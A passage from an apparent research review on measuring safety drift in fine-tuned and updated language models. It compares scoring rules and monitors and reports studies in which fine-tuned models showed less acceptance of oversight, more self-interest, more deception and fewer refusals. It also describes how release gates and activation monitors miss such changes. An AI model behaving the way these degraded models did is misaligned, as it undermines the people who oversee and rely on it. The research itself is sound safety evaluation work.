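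The rule's strictness depends on the words in parentheses. If the evaluator retested an exact copy of the reference model, it would score higher by chance on about half of the benchmarks. With ten benchmarks and no allowance for error, the copy would pass all of them only about once in a thousand attempts. The Code gives no figure for a negligible margin, but it tells providers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". This suggests that uncertainty should count against the new model, as in a non-inferiority test. A provider could still read the benchmark condition as a fixed tolerance, or even as a significance test, which would be easy to pass with a small benchmark.

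### Blocked releases

The most practical objection to separate limits is that they block good models. Zhang, Wu and Qian trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and set a margin of 3 points for each digit. In one experiment, the proposed updates raised average accuracy from about 95% to about 96%, but every update failed the per-digit test. With only 35 to 37 test images per digit and a very cautious error bound, an update could pass only by improving about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when accuracy is already 95%.

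Adding questions is the obvious remedy, but protecting fewer behaviors also helps. In the running example, cutting the list from ten behaviors to three raises an unchanged model's chance of passing from 11% to 52%.

Another option is to require proof that a score hasn't fallen too far only where harm would be grave. Suppose the evaluator applies the 5-point non-inferiority test to refusing harmful requests and accepting oversight, and Bonferroni-corrected significance tests to the other eight dimensions. An unchanged model then passes 61% of the time, and release A passes less than 1% of the time. If the 7-point fall were in one of the other eight dimensions, that dimension's test would detect it 84% of the time. Spotify's rule similarly uses non-inferiority tests for guardrails and significance tests for everything else.

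A developer whose model fails may adjust it and try again on the same questions. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the limit. When any candidate that passed could be released, a harmful one got through 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates cut this to 3%. An evaluator can therefore skip the correction for the number of behaviors, but not the one for the number of attempts. Using fresh questions for each attempt does not remove the problem, because with enough attempts a harmful candidate will pass by luck.

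### Where the margins come from

Critics can also call the margins arbitrary. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, a 5-point margin allows a fall to 90%, which doubles the number it complies with. Someone who finds that unacceptable might choose a 1-point margin, but that takes 25 times as many questions for the same chance of passing. For refusals alone, that means about 15,000 per version instead of 600.

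Zero tolerance is rarely possible. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents that handle credit cases. A new version passes only if it makes significantly fewer errors of the kind it was meant to fix and gets wrong no more than 0.5% of the cases the old version got right. The allowance is above zero because the agents' answers vary from run to run, so almost any change will turn some correct answer into a wrong one.

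Evaluators can at least base a margin on measured changes in behavior. Richter and colleagues measured how far the toxicity of a model's answers shifts when only the sampling settings change, when the model is fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, and when its safety restrictions are removed. An evaluator could set the margin above the shift caused by sampling settings and well below the shift caused by removing safety restrictions. Richter and colleagues also suggest that how strict the margin should be depends on its use, since a developer tracking its own fine-tuning can accept more change than a regulator checking that a company still offers the certified model.

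Other summary scores contain arbitrary choices too. Equal weights imply that all behaviors matter equally, and the max-norm sets limits according to measurement noise. Outsiders can more easily dispute a separate margin, such as "refusals may fall by up to 2 points", than a weight of 0.20. This helps only if evaluators fix the margins before they see the results. Otherwise, they can widen whichever margin the new version exceeds.

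### Many small falls

Separate limits do not directly add up small losses. In the table above, the non-inferiority rule blocks release B most of the time, but only because the measurements are too noisy to show that a 2-point fall is smaller than 5 points. With about seven times the original number of questions, release B would pass all ten tests 90% of the time, even though it had become worse on every behavior tested.

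Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest also requiring the aggregate change to pass a test. Suppose the average of the ten dimensions gets its own margin of 1.5 points. With seven times as many questions, an unchanged model would almost always stay within this limit, and release B would almost never do so. The evaluator still needs no Bonferroni correction, because a release must pass every test. A gain in the average cannot make up for a breach elsewhere, so the added test can only give another reason to block a release.

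Small declines can also add up over time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied a problem that drug researchers call bio-creep, in which each new product is only slightly worse than the last. They simulated a diagnostic program with two measures: sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy. An update had to be non-inferior on both, with a margin of 5 points, and better on at least one. Each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the next update reversed the two. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Eight updates would lower both by 5 points, even though each update was acceptable compared with the version before it.

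When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures declined substantially. Comparing every update with the original version limits how far the measures can fall, but it allows later versions to lose any gains made since. In a second simulation, where updates first improved and then alternated between worse and better, comparing with the original did little better than approving everything. Feng, Emerson and Simon recommend comparing each update with all previously approved versions. In their simulations, this controlled the decline without blocking many more good updates.

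Chance can cause a similar decline even when the rule is meant to accept only improvements. *TAME* (2026) reports an experiment in which a system repeatedly edited its own prompt and tested the edits on small samples. With no margin for chance error, it accepted 12 edits per run, 45% of which brought no real gain. In 7 of 10 runs, the prompt in use was at some point more than 2 points worse than an earlier one. This never happened with a margin of one or two standard errors. Two runs without a margin, and none with one, also lost more than 20 points in a single category, but two cases are too few to show that the margin made the difference.

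The European code limits this kind of decline by restricting which models can serve as references. A reference model must have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment. A model that skipped part of the assessment because it resembled an older one therefore cannot be the reference for a later model.

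## Is harmful change concentrated or spread out?

An evaluator should watch the average if harm usually appears as a small decline in every behavior. If harm usually appears as a large decline in one or two behaviors, the max-norm and separate limits will detect it far more often than the average will. The calculations so far assume one pattern or the other, so they can't show which is more common. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately make a model worse and then measure several behaviors.

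### A known dose of bad advice

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. The share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice ranged from 0% to 100% across versions of the training set, and the rest were correct. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same. The main comparisons use the model trained only on correct answers as the reference, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning.

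The main experiments covered three dimensions. The first was oversight, measured with the test described earlier, which has 30 questions in six wordings each. The second was self-interest, measured with a test of the same size that checks whether the model declines options that would give it more resources, access or influence than its task needs. The third was refusal of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark.

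Different wordings of one question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan calculated intervals by resampling whole questions. Each resample draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculates the change using all six wordings of each. The middle 95% of the results from 10,000 resamples form the interval. Treating every reply as independent would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of three.

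The null tests gave two false alarms in 40 on self-interest, one on oversight and none on harmful requests. When the classifier scored 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so asking more questions would improve precision more than finding a better scorer. The null tests did not cover differences between servers, which were as large as 3 points for the unmodified Qwen.

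### An overall score that hid two large falls

Before these experiments, Kaplan tried a broader test on Qwen with 47 questions across seven dimensions, including holding a correct answer under pressure from the user, admitting errors, and ignoring instructions hidden in the output of other software. The model trained only on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so the overall score did not reveal a change. But its scores on two dimensions had fallen much further, by about 18 points for self-interest and about 16 for oversight acceptance.

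If all seven dimensions had counted equally, an overall fall of 2.6 points would mean a net loss of about 18 points across them. Self-interest and oversight together lost 34 points, so the other five would have gained about 16, an average of about 3 each, offsetting roughly half of that loss.

The dimensions may not have counted equally, though. Kaplan mentions about 25 prompts per dimension, but the test had 282 prompts, or about 40 for each of the seven dimensions if they were split evenly. If self-interest and oversight had 25 prompts each, their falls would lower the overall score by 3.0 points, and the other dimensions would have needed to gain only half a point. In that case, almost all of the masking came from dilution. With either weighting, the overall score was poor at detecting drift. Its interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 points and a minimum detectable drift of 7.6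 points. With equal weights, a single dimension would have to fall 53 points to lower the overall score that much.

The max-norm and L2 would probably both have flagged the change. The interval for self-interest ran from a fall of about 7 points to one of about 30, so the standard error was around 6 and the fall was about 3 standard errors, above the max-norm cutoff of 2.69 for seven dimensions. Kaplan calls the fall in oversight borderline, which suggests about 2 standard errors. For L2, the two falls together contribute about 13 to the sum of squares and chance adds about 5 from the other dimensions, so the total is about 18, above the cutoff of 14.1. The preliminary run is therefore strong evidence against using the average, but it gives little reason to prefer the max-norm to L2.

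These figures are rough because each dimension had only about seven questions. Kaplan also picked out self-interest and oversight after seeing the results, and the largest of several noisy changes usually looks larger than it is.

### What new questions confirmed

To guard against this, Kaplan wrote new questions for both dimensions and repeated the comparison.

| Share of aligned replies | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
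|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Qwen | 95.6% | 91.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen trained on correct advice | 96.6% | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Qwen trained on harmful advice | 84.5% | 85.8% | 62.3% |

The model trained on harmful advice scored 12 points lower on self-interest than the one trained on correct advice, with an interval of 8 to 17. A second model trained on the same harmful data from a different random starting point gave almost the same result. The oversight score fell by less than 3 points. Kaplan considers this drop only suggestive, partly because it depends on how the classifier handles replies that misunderstand the question.

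Refusals fell by 16 points, more than self-interest did, although refusal had not stood out in the preliminary run. Chance could explain this, since that run could detect only large shifts. The scoring may also have contributed, because the preliminary refusal dimension rewarded both declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A model that complied more often would therefore lose points on some questions and gain them on others.

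These three changes average a fall of about 10 points, or roughly five standard errors, which no evaluator would miss. The overall score failed in the preliminary run because it included several dimensions that had barely changed or had improved. Evaluators usually have to build their test suites before they know which behaviors will change, so the preliminary run is closer to their situation.

### Why one threshold does not fit every behavior

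The same comparison can be more precise on one dimension than on another. This table gives the minimum detectable drift, in percentage points, for four comparisons that showed little or no change in self-interest.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
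| Llama, correct medical advice against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama, prudent financial advice against correct medical advice | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

Part of the difference comes from the starting rate. Qwen with reasoning gives the aligned answer to about 95% of self-interest prompts, which leaves little room for random variation. Llama gives the aligned answer to about 63%. The harmful-request test is the least precise because it has only 35 questions, without alternative wordings.

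Suppose an evaluator flags any change of more than 5 points in the first comparison. An unchanged model would almost never exceed that limit on self-interest, but would exceed it 1.4% of the time on oversight and 34% of the time on harmful requests. Raising the limit to 10.3 points would cut false alarms on harmful requests to 5%, but self-interest would then have to fall by more than 11 points, instead of 3.2, to be detected reliably.

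Standardizing the changes fixes the false alarms but not the lack of data. With a max-norm cutoff for three dimensions, the refusal rate would have to fall by 17 points before the evaluator had an 80% chance of noticing. That is slightly more than the fall caused by training only on harmful advice. Refusals had the loosest effective limit of the three dimensions, though a regulator might care about them most. Detecting a 5-point fall with an ordinary single test would take about 300 harmful requests instead of 35.

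A finding of "no change" should also come with a bound on how large the change could plausibly be. Kaplan gives the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For self-interest in the first comparison, that range is 2.9 points either way, so a large hidden fall is unlikely in that setting. For Qwen without reasoning at a 25% harmful share, it is 9.2 points either way. Recording both only as "no significant change" would hide the fact that the first result is fairly strong reassurance and the second is weak.

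### Reasoning on and off

Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, or answer immediately. Changing this setting does not alter the model's weights, but it greatly affected the measured drift.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
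| Oversight, Qwen without reasoning | −1.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −19.7 | −17.2 |
| Self-interest, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At a 75% harmful share, the model seemed unaffected with reasoning on, but its self-interest score was 30 points lower with reasoning off. Readings of its internal state also changed steadily as the harmful share increased. With reasoning off, the model gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% with reasoning on.

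An evaluator who pooled equal numbers of replies from both settings would report a fall of 16 points, which would be alarming but describe neither setting. If only one reply in ten came from the model without reasoning, the pooled fall would be 4 points. Many evaluators test only the default setting, even though operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money.

The simplest remedy is to treat each setting as a separate dimension. Testing three behaviors in two settings gives six dimensions, which raises the max-norm's cutoff only from 2.39 to 2.64 standard errors. Deciding how many settings to test is harder, because the amount of reasoning can vary. In another experiment, letting the model reason for 256 tokens (a few sentences) reduced the self-interest drift at a 75% harmful share from 21 points to 5.

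Kaplan suggests several possible reasons. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the original safety training a chance to take effect. Finally, reasoning pushes every version toward a perfect score, which leaves little room for differences, but this can explain only part of a 30-point gap.

### When the change is stronger, it spreads

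With reasoning off, scores declined on oversight as well as self-interest, so the change was less concentrated than the default setting suggested. A second AI judge's ratings, from 1 (clearly misaligned) to 7 (clearly aligned), allow a comparison across all three dimensions. The last row compares training on risky financial advice with training on prudent advice. The other rows compare training on fully harmful medical advice with training on correct advice.

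| Model and training | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, medical | −0.60 | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| Llama, medical | −2.14 | −0.41 | −2.03 |
| Qwen without reasoning, medical | −2.28 | −0.89 | −3.09 |
| Llama, financial | −3.19 | −1.52 | −4.74 |

In the mildest case, self-interest accounts for most of the change. In the most severe case, all three scores fall by at least 1.5 points, out of a maximum possible fall of 6. Three dimensions are too few to establish a general rule, but a much larger study found something similar.

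Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen data sets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight behaviors before and after. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the model misbehaves as often as possible. These are the results for five of the models, averaged over the data sets.

| Model | Average of eight behaviors | Largest change | Second largest | Smallest |
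|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.730 (hallucination) | 0.698 (discrimination) | 0.176 (weapons) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 (deception) | 0.406 (hallucination) | 0.080 (weapons) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 (deception) | 0.271 (hallucination) | 0.005 (sycophancy) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 (deception) | 0.066 (hostility to humans) | 0.000 (weapons) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 (deception) | 0.003 (hallucination) | −0.001 (discrimination) |

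"Weapons" here means help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ministral became worse at nearly everything, while Gemma 4 changed mainly in deception.

The scale exaggerates how concentrated Gemma 4's change was. The unmodified model already gave deceptive answers to 70% of the deception questions, so the scale divides the increase in deception by the remaining 30 percentage points. Deception rose by 12 percentage points and hostility to humans by 7. Even so, the average rise was only 3.6 points, and an evaluator with a 5-point limit on the average would have passed the model.

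### The case for spread change

Emergent misalignment is the best argument for expecting change to be spread out, because training on one narrow task affects unrelated behavior. Zhang and colleagues studied what shapes the effect and warn that it gives bad actors an easy way to misalign a model "across the board". If one underlying shift drives all the behaviors, an evaluator loses little information by averaging them.

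Domingues and colleagues tested this idea on all 104 combinations of model and data set. They looked for independent patterns of change and calculated how much of the variation each one explained. If λ₁ to λ₈ are the amounts explained by the eight patterns, the effective number of dimensions is

(λ₁ + … + λ₈)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₈²)

This measure equals 8 if the behaviors vary independently and equally, and 1 if they always move together. The result was 1.63. A single pattern, in which all eight behaviors worsen together, explained 77.5% of the variation. Shuffling the data to break any link between behaviors gave 7.38, so the agreement was not due to chance.

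That is substantial evidence of a common cause, but it does not show that the behaviors change by equal amounts. The calculation measures whether a model that changes more than others in one behavior also changes more in the rest. Much of the agreement may come from the gap between Ministral, where nearly everything became worse, and Qwen3.8, where almost nothing did. Domingues and colleagues also subtracted each data set's average pattern before the calculation, which removed any tendency for particular training data to affect particular behaviors.

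The exceptions matter for safety. Deception dominated the second pattern, which explained 9.8% of the variation, and help with weapons dominated the third. The average also tracked these two behaviors least well.

A single number is therefore better at measuring how much a model has changed than at identifying which behaviors changed. Most research on emergent misalignment uses the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, this share correlated at 0.84 with the average change in the eight behaviors. But two models with exactly the same share typically differed by 0.28 on the behavior where they differed most, four times what sampling error would produce. After training on insecure code, the average score on the eight questions was zero, although discrimination had risen by 0.18.

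The differences were largest among models with low or moderate scores and narrowed among the worst ones, which fits Kaplan's results. A simple explanation is that when a change is severe, many behaviors approach their worst possible level and have less room to differ. Severe changes are easy to detect with any of the four rules, so the choice of rule matters most for mild changes, which are more likely to be concentrated.

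Some of the apparent spread may also come from a loss of ability. Ministral lost nearly 7 points on capability tests, and its share of coherent replies fell by 23 points. A model that becomes generally less competent will make more mistakes on many safety tests, which will worsen its average score even if its inclinations have not changed.

### Training on harmless data

Most customers who fine-tune a model do not train it on harmful advice, so the models studied by Kaplan and by Domingues and colleagues do not represent typical fine-tuning well. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety. In Kaplan's experiments, training Llama on correct medical advice reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points but left self-interest almost unchanged. The same training reduced refusals by 31 points in Qwen without reasoning, while self-interest improved by 5 points. Kaplan did not plan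 these comparisons in advance, but they suggest that harmless training can also cause concentrated change.

The choice of reference model also matters. An evaluator who compares a harmful fine-tune with a harmless one will miss any damage the two share. A customer deciding whether to deploy a fine-tuned model therefore needs a comparison with the original model.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four models on harmless data from up to five fields. They averaged refusal rates over seven benchmarks, and the average fell in 15 of 16 cases. Training on code lowered the average by 0.3 points for one model but by 64.5 points for another.

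The seven benchmarks sometimes gave conflicting results. A Llama model trained on medical data refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. The model would have seemed much safer to an evaluator using only HarmBench than to an evaluator using only AdvBench.

Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned an assistant for credit decisions on 1,035 loan cases. Its refusal rate on general safety tests fell by 4 points, from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that invited it to break fair-lending rules, the share of replies that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test had only 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to zero and biased replies rose from 16 to 23, a rise that is still unlikely to be chance.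 None of the four rules would have caught the rise in biased reasoning if the evaluator had run only the general tests.

Even the direction of change can depend on the benchmark. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on harmless tasks and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks. After training on school mathematics problems, Llama 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, but more on clearly malicious prompts from another, BeaverTails. The original model gave harmful answers to only about 5% of all prompts, so the differences may be small and partly due to chance. In an average over the two benchmarks, these changes would offset each other, although both benchmarks are meant to measure the same behavior.

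The choice of scorer can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. As the smallest model was trained longer on a general set of instructions, one AI judge rated fewer of its answers as harmful, while another rated it as complying with more requests. Both results could be correct, since a model can comply with an unsafe request without saying anything dangerous.

Some of the largest apparent changes were measurement errors. Models trained on multiple-choice science questions began to answer safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge labeled many of these replies unsafe. For Qwen 8B, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 7% to 36%. A max-norm or a separate limit on harmful answers would flag this change, but the evaluator would have to read some replies to discover that the model had lost the ability to answer rather than become more willing to cause harm.

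Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety results. A large change in one dimension in a single test may therefore reflect the test as much as the model, so an evaluator should retest that dimension before concluding that harm is concentrated there.

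### Three generations of four open models

In all the experiments above, researchers fine-tuned the models themselves. Kaplan did not test developers' own updates, which mix many kinds of training and usually aim to improve the model. The audit by Fan and colleagues, which includes the Gemma results discussed earlier, covers eight such updates. The average size of a change on one benchmark was 8.0 points, compared with 2.2 in a simulation of unchanged models.

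| Update | Average change | Largest fall | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi, first to second | +7.2 | −2.0 (TruthfulQA) | +15.5 (BBQ) |
| Yi, second to third | +7.3 | −4.0 (CrowS-Pairs) | +13.0 (ToxiGen) |
| Qwen, first to second | +5.4 | −8.7 (XSTest) | +24.3 (BBQ) |
| Qwen, second to third | −11.7 | −26.6 (TruthfulQA) | none |
| Mistral, first to second | −0.9 | −5.2 (ToxiGen) | +6.5 (BBQ) |
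| Mistral, second to third | +3.3 | −1.2 (TruthfulQA) | +6.5 (ToxiGen) |
| Gemma, first to second | +0.8 | −9.6 (TruthfulQA) | +13.6 (XSTest) |
| Gemma, second to third | +7.2 | −5.5 (TruthfulQA) | +34.7 (BBQ) |

The average score rose in six of the eight updates, but at least one benchmark score fell in each of those six. Some of those drops are small enough to be chance, but the drops of 8.7 and 9.6 points probably are not. Scores on TruthfulQA fell in five of the eight updates, while scores on BBQ, the social-bias test, rose in six, often by a lot. An evaluator who looked only at the average of the five benchmarks would repeatedly miss losses in truthfulness because gains on the bias test offset them.

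Only the second Qwen update lowered every score, and even then two benchmarks accounted for 83% of the total fall. An update can therefore lower every score while most of the decline is concentrated in a few.

A simple measure of concentration is the largest change's share of the sum of squared changes. With five benchmarks, this share would be 20% if all changed equally and 100% if only one changed. It averages 56% across the eight updates, close to the roughly 55% expected from five independent changes drawn from the same normal distribution. The audit therefore gives no reason to expect either an even decline or a single isolated one. An evaluator of ordinary updates would do better with L2, or with the average and the max-norm together, than with a score suited to only one of these patterns.

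It is uncertain how far this extends to the most capable models. Fan and colleagues tested nothing larger than 12 billion parameters, and successive generations sometimes differed in size as well as training. Domingues and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility to emergent misalignment. Their two newest models changed least, though the unusual design of one may have reduced the effect of the fine-tuning method. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in the much more capable GPT-4o, so the effect is not confined to small models. However, they reported a single rate of misaligned answers, which does not show how evenly the misalignment spread across behaviors.

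## How much warning one number loses: a test on fine-tuned models

An evaluator can find out what a summary score loses by applying several summaries to the same models and counting the harmful models that each summary misses. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* while fine-tuning four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2). Their summaries describe changes inside a model rather than in its answers, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries of behavior. But they show how much an evaluator can learn from the size of a change and how much from its pattern.

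### Seven readings from inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, with 3,584 or 4,096 entries in these four models. Many traits seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of possible activations, so that the further a model's activations lie along a direction, the more the model shows that trait.

Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions telling the model to show it and five telling it to do the opposite. One instruction for harmlessness told the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and one of its opposites told it to help regardless. They paired every instruction with the same 30 questions and recorded the activations at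 one middle layer just before the model began to answer. This gave 150 lists of activations for each side. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of one:

d = (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖

where h₊ and h₋ are the averages with and without the trait, and ‖ ‖ stands for L2 length. The directions come from the original model and stay fixed during fine-tuning.

Every ten training steps, Nghiem and colleagues took a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the partly trained model. They gave it 115 neutral prompts, averaged its activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each direction:

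change in trait = (h_checkpoint − h_original) · d

The seven results form the drift vector. Each dimension measures something inside the model rather than its behavior, and Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating any of them as a test of the trait it is named after. They divide the drift vector by the length of the original activations because the typical size of activations differs by a factor of about 80 between the models.

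### From seven readings to an alarm

To measure how harmful each checkpoint was, Nghiem and colleagues had it answer 72 open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. GPT-4o graded the answers, and a checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned.

The researchers then fitted a regressor for each model to predict its rate of misaligned answers from the drift vector. They calibrated the regressors on data from fine-tuning on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture containing some answers to harmful requests, and school mathematics problems. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

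The test used 36 training runs on three other data sets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. A false alarm here means an alarm on one of the 251 safe checkpoints. Training had changed these checkpoints too, so this is a harder test than comparing an unchanged model with itself.

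Two of the regressors combine the same readings in different ways. Ridge regression predicts the rate from a weighted sum of the readings, with a penalty that keeps the weights small, so its prediction is a weighted index whose weights come from data instead of judgment. A random forest averages many decision trees, each sorting checkpoints by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the honesty reading has fallen by more than a certain amount. The forest can therefore respond to particular combinations of readings.

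### What each summary missed

The table compares the seven readings with two single-number summaries. One is the L2 length of the change in activations, and the other is the checkpoint's position on the dominant axis, the weighted combination of the seven readings that varies most between training runs. The last column gives the chance that the monitor predicts a higher rate for a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint than for a randomly chosen safe one.

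| Input to the monitor | Regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 95.9% |
| Dominant axis | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 93.9% |
| Seven readings | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 93.6% |
| Seven readings | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 98.9% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the L2 monitor missed 52 dangerous checkpoints and the seven-number monitor missed 4. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so Nghiem and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole runs. The intervals for the share missed are 12% to 39% for the L2 monitor and 0.4% to 3.6% for the seven-number monitor, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

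However, the L2 length covers the whole activation vector, including thousands of directions that may be unrelated to the seven traits. The gap between 24.0% and 1.8% therefore combines the effect of choosing relevant readings with the effect of reducing them to one number. The dominant axis is a fairer comparison because it is built from the same seven readings, and it still missed 41 dangerous checkpoints.

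The benefit of keeping several dimensions depended on the regressor and on which dimensions were kept. With ridge regression, the seven readings missed almost as many dangerous checkpoints as the dominant axis did and raised over four times as many false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues also tried seven directions for style, such as humor and formality, and seven random directions. Even with a random forest, the style directions missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints and the random directions missed 43.9%, both more than the single L2 length did. The more flexible random forest was not always better than ridge. When the inputs were the seven directions in which each model's activations varied most during calibration, ridge missed 18.0% and the random forest missed 58.5%.

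The last column suggests that the single numbers contain more information than their miss rates imply. The L2 monitor ranked a dangerous checkpoint below a safe one about 4% of the time, compared with 1% for the seven readings. It missed dangerous checkpoints partly because the 6% alarm level suited the new data badly. A better level would have caught more of them, but an evaluator would need labeled results from the new training data to choose it.

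The misses were also very unevenly distributed. More than half of the L2 monitor's misses came from Llama's three runs on subtly wrong advice, and 35 of the dominant axis's 41 misses came from Llama. The dominant axis had no misses on Qwen, so an evaluator who had tested it only on that model might have concluded that one number was enough.

### Why the dominant axis is not enough

The dominant axis explains 78.6% of the variance between the final drift vectors of the 48 calibration runs. Fine-tuning generally moves models along this axis, lowering the readings for harmlessness and helpfulness and raising the reading for power-seeking. The axis hardly rotated when Nghiem and colleagues left out any one data set. An evaluator might therefore expect to learn most of what the seven readings show from a model's position on this axis.

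Two of the Llama models both ended at about 0.49 on the axis but gave misaligned answers at different rates. The model trained on insecure code gave them 4.0% of the time, and the model trained on subtly wrong advice gave them 29.2% of the time. With 72 questions per model, this gap is about four standard errors. The two models' drift vectors differed in their other components.

There is no contradiction, because variance measures how much runs differ, not how much the differences matter. Suppose two readings usually fall together, by 0 to 10 units, and a model becomes dangerous when one falls one unit further than the other. Their average would account for nearly all the variance but would barely help identify the dangerous models.

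Three traits, harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, make up about 73% of the squared weights that define the dominant axis. A random forest that used only the readings for these three traits missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint. Using harmlessness, honesty and corrigibility instead gave the same decisions as using all seven readings.

Honesty alone missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, which is the study's best evidence for using a single number. Nghiem and colleagues chose it from the calibration data, without looking at the test results, but they do not say how many false alarms it raised. The right number can evidently give almost as much warning as all seven. Choosing it in advance is difficult, however, because the useful traits differ between models. When Nghiem and colleagues removed one trait at a time, honesty was the most important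 of the seven for Mistral but only the sixth for Llama and Qwen.

### How far harmless training moves a model

A large drift would be easier to interpret if only harmful training caused it. To test whether harmless training also causes it, Nghiem and colleagues used a data set of answers that encourage reckless behavior in extreme sports, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. The researchers trained each of the four models three times on each version, so that the runs differed only in the content of the answers.

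The models trained on reckless answers had misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, while those trained on safe answers never averaged more than 0.5%. But training on safe answers also moved the models. The drift vector after safe training was 72% as long as after reckless training in Llama, and 65% as long in Qwen. Kaplan, using the same readings, found that correct medical advice moved Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as harmful content moved it beyond that.

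Harmless training also moved Llama further than dangerous training moved any of the other three models. A single limit on the length of the drift vector would therefore either block the harmless Llama or pass all three dangerous models. A separate limit for each model could work, but evaluators would have to know how far harmless training normally moves each one.

The pattern of the seven readings separated the two kinds of training better. In Llama, the misalignment rate predicted for harmless training was 21% of the rate predicted for dangerous training, and in Qwen it was 39%. Across all the checkpoints from this experiment, the random forest missed 6 of the 96 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones. The six it missed had measured misalignment rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, close enough to the threshold that a single answer could change the label, since a checkpoint with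 five misaligned answers out of 72 counts as dangerous and one with four counts as safe.

A single score can still work well when the evaluator compares it with scores from clean training. *CANARY* (2026) describes a score calculated from a model's internal activations, with an alarm level two standard deviations above the average for clean training. The score perfectly separated clean from contaminated training even when only 1% of the data was harmful. Under a restricted form of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, it ranked a contaminated model above a clean one only about 83% of the time. Nghiem and colleagues also used LoRA for their main experiments, but with a less restrictive setting.

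### Should an evaluator discount the common direction?

If most fine-tuning moves models along one axis, an evaluator might want to ignore that movement and look for anything unusual. Mahalanobis distance would largely do this if the evaluator estimated normal variation from past fine-tuning runs. It whitens the data, which means it rescales every axis to have the same variance. The dominant axis has about 22 times the average variance of the other six, so a change along it would add about 1/22 as much to the squared distance as an equal change along a typical other axis.

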